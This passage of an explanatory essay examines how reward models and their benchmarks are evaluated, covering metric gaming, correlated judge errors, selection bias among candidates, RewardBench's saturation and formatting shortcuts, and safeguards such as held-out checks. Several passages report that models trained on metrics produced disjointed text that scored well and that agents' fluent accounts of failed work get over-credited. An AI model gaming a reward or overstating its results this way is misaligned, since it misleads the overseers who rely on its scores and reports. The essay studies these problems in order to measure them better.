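*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) gives some reason to take this regress seriously. Evaluation metrics and reward models both take generated text and return a score for its quality. The main difference is that people use metrics to monitor a language model and reward models to train it.

Researchers have often used metrics as rewards. Before RLHF, they trained translation and summarisation models on word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE, and the models learned to write disjointed text that scored well. Later metrics compared meanings, which reduced the problem. One of them, BLEURT, appeared in 2020 and went through the translation field's yearly test of metrics, and by 2021 researchers were trying it as a reward.

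Gehrmann also tested a translation metric on the translation part of a multilingual RewardBench, where the reward model has to pick the translation that human raters scored higher. The benchmark's makers had concluded from the hard pairs that reward models needed more sophisticated mechanisms. Gehrmann tried the same pairs on CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with only 550 million parameters.

| Hard translation pairs | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
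|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

CometKiwi rivalled or beat the two much larger models on German and Chinese output, but did worse than both on English output. So for some translation work, a developer could have found a better reward among existing metrics.

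Gehrmann still wants the two fields to share methods without merging. A metric no longer provides independent evidence about the result once a developer trains on it. A merged field might also settle on a few benchmarks, and everyone would then tune their models to the same flaws. A general benchmark may also be a poor test of a company's reward model, because that model has to apply the company's own rules about what to refuse.

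### Checks that cannot replace the reward

The regress holds only if anyone who can check a reward can also train on the check. Often they can't, because the check is too slow or expensive. If people need an hour to check each answer against its sources, they can't score every answer in a training run, but they can compare two finished policies on a few hundred answers.

Some measures, such as how varied the answers are, apply only to whole policies. Others are reliable for comparing policies but not for comparing individual answers. Suppose one policy's answers are all 0.1 points better than another's, and a measure adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. If we compare one answer from each policy, the better policy's answer scores higher only 53% of the time. If we compare the average scores of 2,000 answers from each, the better policy scores higher more than 99%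 of the time. This may partly explain why Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's skill at ranking whole chatbots hardly predicted how well it would train one.

The regress also assumes that a check must be more accurate than the reward. In fact it only has to make different mistakes. Suppose the reward and the check each equal true quality plus a random error, with all variances equal to 1. Answers that the reward scores at 3 then have an average quality of 1.5. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors,

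average score from the check = 1.5 × (1 + ρ)

If the check's errors are independent of the reward's, the check scores these answers at 1.5 on average, which reveals all of the overrating even though the check is as noisy as the reward. If the errors are identical, the check gives the answers the same average of 3 that the reward gives, so none of the overrating shows.

An evaluation is likely to share the training's errors when both use the same kind of approval, as in OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o. *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (Wang, 2025) describes a related problem with the benchmark RMB. RMB's scores correlate well with the results of trained policies, but GPT-4 both labelled the benchmark and judged the policies. A GPT-4 bias towards its own style could therefore raise the correlation without any improvement in the policies.

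Using two different judges may not help much. Gehrmann asked several language models whether the source article supported a summary, and they matched the human verdict 70% to 74% of the time. If Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had made independent errors, they would have agreed about 60% of the time. They agreed 89% of the time, so both must have contradicted the human verdict on more than a fifth of the summaries. Human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so the models may have been right in some of these cases.

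Known outcomes provide a more independent check. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) fits a judge's rubric to AI agents' attempts at tasks, using labels that record whether each attempt succeeded. It then measures how often the judge passes failed attempts. The paper argues that these labels keep the judge from coming to favour fluent accounts of failed work. This solution is not available where nobody can observe or agree on success.

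A check can be useful without producing a score. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL, a widely used training library, that corrupted GRPO's updates. The training loss still fell normally, and the policy seemed to improve. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with the specification for another model, DeepSeek-V3.

### Selection is already optimisation

A measure kept out of training is still optimised if people use it to choose among finished reward models. Suppose 100 reward models have normally distributed true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and a benchmark adds independent, normally distributed error of the same size. Their scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top model scores about 3.5 above the mean. On average,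 half of that, about 1.8, is true quality and the other half is benchmark error.

| Reward models compared | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality of the truly best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The winner's score is about twice its true quality, even though nobody cheated or trained on the benchmark. On a second benchmark with fresh errors, the winner among 100 reward models would average only 1.8. Selecting it was still worthwhile, because one picked at random has an expected quality of 0.

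Luck matters more as the candidates become more alike. If their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, the top score among 100 candidates is about 2.6, of which only 0.2 comes from quality rather than luck.

In this example, a higher score always means higher expected quality, but real errors may not be simple noise, as Wen and colleagues found with reward models. Developers who keep changing their data and methods to raise a score may find features that raise it but that users do not want, so true quality can fall while the score rises.

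### How the first RewardBench reached its ceiling

For *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) assembled about 3,000 pairs of answers on chat, safety, mathematics and code. They looked for pairs where one answer was better for a reason they could verify, such as a bug in the other answer. Disagreement between raters limited accuracy on older test sets to 60–70%, but a good reward model was supposed to judge all of these pairs correctly.

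According to Wang, the best score rose from 86% at the launch in March 2024 to over 95% by December. Wang personally estimates that about 95% of the labels are correct. If that is right, a perfect reward model would score about 95%, and a higher score would require agreeing with wrong labels.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had already reported a score of 96.8 in *Skywork-Reward*, for a reward model they chose not to release. If we treat that score as a plain percentage and accept Wang's estimate, the model agreed with at least 36% of the wrong labels. Liu and colleagues said it was unclear whether the score reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

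The correct label in the mathematics pairs could be guessed from formatting alone, because the right solution always put its result in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always put it after an "Answer" heading. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the formats, and accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same answer. It scored 1.7 to 5.7 points lower on the four parts of the original RewardBench than a reward model trained in the usual way, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have picked the usual model. But the paraphrase-trained model lost less accuracy when they altered the wording or format, and a language model aligned with it gave better outputs in up to 59% of comparisons.

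Evidence from Skywork suggests that leaked test questions are not the main reason for the high scores. About 5,000 of its 80,000 training pairs had prompts that overlapped with RewardBench. When Liu and colleagues removed most of these and retrained, the larger model's score rose from 93.8 to 94.3. But developers can tune to a benchmark without any leak. The same paper used RewardBench scores to compare eight loss functions and pick the best, which is a smaller version of the selection among 100 reward models.

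Malik and colleagues, who built RewardBench 2, found another possible sign of tuning. Scores on the two versions of RewardBench were less closely correlated for other developers' reward models than for the team's own, which the team thought might indicate "metric capture" by the first version. But the team's models shared much of their training data and code, and some were deliberately bad. Either fact could strengthen the correlation among those models, even if other developers had not tuned theirs to the benchmark.

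*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and newer benchmarks. The scores were positively correlated overall, but models that scored above 90 on RewardBench did not reliably do better on the other benchmarks than models that scored about 80. The last column below gives each model's average score on six newer benchmarks, taken from the paper's results, which also cover models not shown here.

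| Model | First RewardBench | Average of six newer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 70.2 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 67.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The top two models have almost the same score on the first RewardBench but are more than three points apart on the newer benchmarks. The smallest model ranks last on the first RewardBench and second on the others, though it is one of the researchers' own. The researchers also found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the leaderboard had fewer independent entries than it seemed to.

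### Measuring the benchmarks

Researchers who want better benchmarks need some way to compare them, and that measure can become a target too. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, propose to judge a benchmark by how well it predicts overoptimisation. They plot the proxy and gold rewards under best-of-n sampling and calculate

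γ = area between the two curves / area under the gold curve

When γ is 0, the curves coincide. If the gold reward is d(1 − 0.25d) and the proxy reward is d(1 − 0.05d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, γ is about 0.54 up to n = 1,000.

They measured γ for 14 reward models on mathematics problems, with correctness as the gold reward. Each model had to score 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems. The γ values predicted the outcome of PPO well, with an r² (the share of variation explained) above 0.7.

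Kim and colleagues then tried 16 benchmark designs that need less computation. The one used for mathematics in the first RewardBench, which pairs human solutions with faulty ones from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF, explained at most 3% of the variation in γ. One reason may be that the human solutions were shorter, averaging 219 tokens compared with 407 for the machine-written ones. The best designs compared several right and wrong solutions from many language models, and explained up to 94% of the variation.

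But the designs that predicted γ best were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design had an r² close to 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that the scoring rule matters. A strict rule requires every right solution to outscore every wrong one. They suggest that this tracks γ and best-of-n results closely, whereas PPO depends more on a stable learning signal than on a perfect ranking. They therefore advise benchmark designers to treat γ as "a useful tool, rather than the end goal".

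With only 14 reward models, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance. The advice is still sound, because γ describes best-of-n sampling on one set of mathematics problems, and a benchmark built to match it perfectly might be a poor guide to other tasks and training methods.

### Keeping a measure useful

A secret test set stops developers from training on the questions, but they can still choose whichever version scores highest. Limiting a developer to five submissions instead of 100 reduces the winner's expected overrating from 1.8 to 0.8. Secrecy also makes faults in the test set harder to find. Wu and colleagues could discover the formatting giveaway because RewardBench was public.

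New questions show when a model's earlier score came from luck or memorised prompts. Wu and colleagues note that many leading models in other areas do worse when researchers collect a new test set by the same method. But the new set can inherit the method's faults. Wang points out that the multilingual RewardBench has the faults of the English original because it is largely a translation. In RewardBench 2, which has mostly new prompts, Wang found a factuality question where the answer marked correct broke a requirement that the rejected answers met.

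Using several benchmarks reduces the effect of luck, provided their errors differ. If a developer chose among the 100 reward models by their average on four benchmarks with independent errors, the winner's true quality would be 2.2 instead of 1.8. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be only 2.0. Developers could still tune their models to the average, although this should be harder than tuning to one benchmark.

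Developers can keep one measure out of their decisions. The Skywork-Reward-V2 team used one set of human-checked comparisons to decide which version of the reward model to keep and what kinds of data to add. They checked progress on a separate human-labelled set, but made no decisions based on it. Scores on the first set may rise partly because the team selected for them, a direct source of bias that the second set avoids.

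A final check by people is hard to optimise because it happens late and rarely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements of the finished system, along with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. The people doing the final check should answer a different question from the original raters, so that they can catch errors the raters missed. For example, people who received personal advice could report a month later whether it helped, instead of whether they liked the answer.

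Even this check becomes less reliable if a developer keeps retraining until a policy passes. Suppose every version has the same flaw and an independent 20% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of the first five versions passes is then 67%. The developer should therefore record every failed attempt, because a pass on the fifth try is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.
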